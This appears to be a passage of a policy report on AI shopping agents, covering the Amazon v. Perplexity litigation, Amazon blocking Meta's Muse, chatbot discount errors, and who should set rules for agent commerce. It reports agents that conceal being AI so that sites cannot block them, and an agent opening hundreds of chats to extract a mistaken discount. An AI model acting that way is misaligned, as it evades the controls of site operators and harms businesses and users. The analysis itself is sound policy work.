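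Prices also move together for innocent reasons. If the wholesale price rose from $80 to $90, both sellers would charge more. The marketplace would need cost data to tell the difference, and it might have little incentive to check. With a 10 per cent commission, it earns $9,000 a week from either 1,000 sales at $90 or 900 sales at $100. At the higher price, 100 customers don't buy and the rest pay $10 more per unit. Since neither the sellers nor the marketplace lose anything, a competition authority needs access to the pricing records too.

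### A shopping agent that Amazon did not want

The purchasing agent in the first example had the marketplace's permission to operate there. Perplexity, an American AI company, sells no goods on Amazon, but in 2025 it released a browser called Comet with an agent that shops there for its users. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow this. Comet's agent did not identify itself to websites as an AI agent. Identifying itself that way would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

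The Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks its agent, the Assistant, to find a product, the agent takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon therefore receives requests only from the user's browser, although Perplexity's servers determine what to click.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered it decisive that Amazon had not given permission, whether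 or not the users had. The appeals court suspended the order while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

On appeal, Amazon argued that Perplexity itself was accessing its site, because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant. Unlike an ordinary browser, which displays pages, the Assistant moves through the site by itself. Amazon also cited a 2016 case in which the same appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had agreed to the messages.

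Perplexity replied that its computers never contacted Amazon's. Amazon sent its pages to the user, whose browser sent screenshots to Perplexity. On this view, the Assistant resembles a browser that fills in the user's address at the checkout, and it has no intentions beyond the user's request.

Perplexity won on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for three judges that the law punishes access by a person or a company, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Sending instructions to the Assistant did not by itself mean that Perplexity had accessed them too. The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal law broadly, partly because Amazon's reading could have made ordinary customers accomplices to a crime.

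They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but customers who chose to use it might not blame Amazon for that. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

In August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according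 to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

### Two permissions

In the August ruling, the judges decided only who was entering Amazon's computers. They did not decide whether Amazon's objection made the entry unauthorised, so the ruling does not establish that a customer's permission is enough, though news reports could leave that impression. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users accept.

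A customer can let an agent use their account, and the shop can decide whether to admit agents at all, but neither permission includes the other. The Assistant may do exactly what its user wants and still break Amazon's rules. Amazon could also allow an agent that then buys a television nobody asked for.

Amazon's terms give it a clear claim against customers who use the Assistant, but it presumably would rather not sue them. A claim against Perplexity is harder, since it was the customers who agreed to the terms. Blocking an assistant is quicker than suing. On 20 September Amazon began to block Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

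Some of Amazon's objections are reasonable. A shop has good reason to want to know whether it is dealing with a person, and to worry about where customers' passwords end up. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, and it has launched AI agents of its own, so it has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out as well as a legitimate interest in security. An outsider cannot easily tell which interest led Amazon to block a particular agent.

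The ruling also leaves open who should pay when a shopping agent makes a mistake. The judges expressly did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other kinds of case. If the Assistant orders ten kettles instead of one, the customer is probably bound to Amazon, subject to its returns policy, because the customer sent the agent. Treating the customer as the one who "accesses" the site works for a hacking law, but it would be a poor reason to make the customer bear the whole loss rather than share it with Perplexity, which designed the agent and chose its steps.

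### Agents in systems built for people

Unlike Amazon, most companies that deal with the public don't have the staff to detect unannounced agents, and many tested their systems only with people. Suppose a retailer's chatbot wrongly offers a 50 per cent discount in 2 per cent of conversations in which someone asks for one. A person who tries twice has about a 4 per cent chance of getting it. An agent that opens 200 conversations has a 98 per cent chance, even though the chatbot's error rate is the same.

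The retailer can prevent this on its own. Its software can reject any discount above 10 per cent, whatever the chatbot has offered, and limit how many conversations each account may start. The limit on conversations fails if an agent can open new accounts. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only around 17,000 people.

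Reid and colleagues place a customer in the federated setting only if the company can rely on the customer to follow its terms. Someone who has logged in to Amazon and uses a forbidden agent therefore belongs in the open setting, along with strangers. A company can't safely assume that it shares governance with customers just because they have logged in and ticked a box to accept its terms.

Customers who buy through an agent may also lose some protection. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, can sometimes undo the order if the system gave them no chance to correct the mistake. The rule covers errors by an individual, so it is doubtful whether it helps someone whose agent made the mistake.

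Stability Solutions, the blockchain company that has staff check outside messages, sets different limits for internal and external agents. Its internal agents can read as much company information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. The company gave Howard, the agent it built to answer questions from outsiders, a separate memory. IMDA reports that the internal agents select what goes into that memory.

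The separate memory is a strong limit, because Howard can't reveal a document it never received. The weak point is how documents are selected, since an internal agent that misjudges one could put a trade secret into Howard's memory. A software rule that lets only approved categories through would be safer. Stability Solutions expects to stop having staff check messages as Howard improves, but it hasn't published the error rate at which it would do so.

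### Who should write the shared rules

A marketplace can supply most of what the purchasing agent's company couldn't create alone. It can verify each seller, timestamp messages, define "delivery", hold payments during a cooling-off period and expel cheats. It also sees all the prices at once. But its owner writes the rules to suit itself. Amazon decides which agents may shop with it while offering its own agents, and a marketplace that earns a commission has little reason to investigate high prices.

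Open standards, which companies adopt voluntarily, don't depend on one owner. Common formats for agents' credentials already exist, but according to Reid and colleagues no widely trusted body issues the credentials. The web had a similar problem with secure connections until the non-profit Let's Encrypt began to issue free certificates automatically. Nobody has found the money or the authority to do the same for agents. An open standard also has no arbitrator, so the buyer with the wrong servers would still have to go to court, even knowing who sold them.

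Large companies are meanwhile writing their own protocols for purchases by agents. IMDA lists separate ones from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. If sellers adopt different protocols, a buyer may have to support all three. Payment networks may get further because they already connect banks and shops that don't know one another. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that notifies the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank when an agent, rather than the cardholder, is making a purchase.

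For trade between companies, marketplace rules look like the better choice for now. The parties can read the terms beforehand, the sums are often large enough to justify a dispute procedure, and a buyer who dislikes one marketplace can usually find another. Open formats for identities and logs would make switching easier, because a seller could take its record of honest deals to a new marketplace.

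Consumer shopping is different, because many people can't easily replace Amazon. Shops want agents to identify themselves, but if a shop uses that information only to block them, agents that do so will lose customers to agents that don't. A fairer rule would require agents to identify themselves and large shops to admit any agent that meets published conditions, such as how it stores passwords. Amazon would keep its security rules but have to apply them to its own agents too. Amazon has no commercial reason to accept this, so a legislature or regulator would have to impose it. Until one does, a company that relies on an agent to buy from another company's site should have an employee who can finish the purchase if the agent is blocked.
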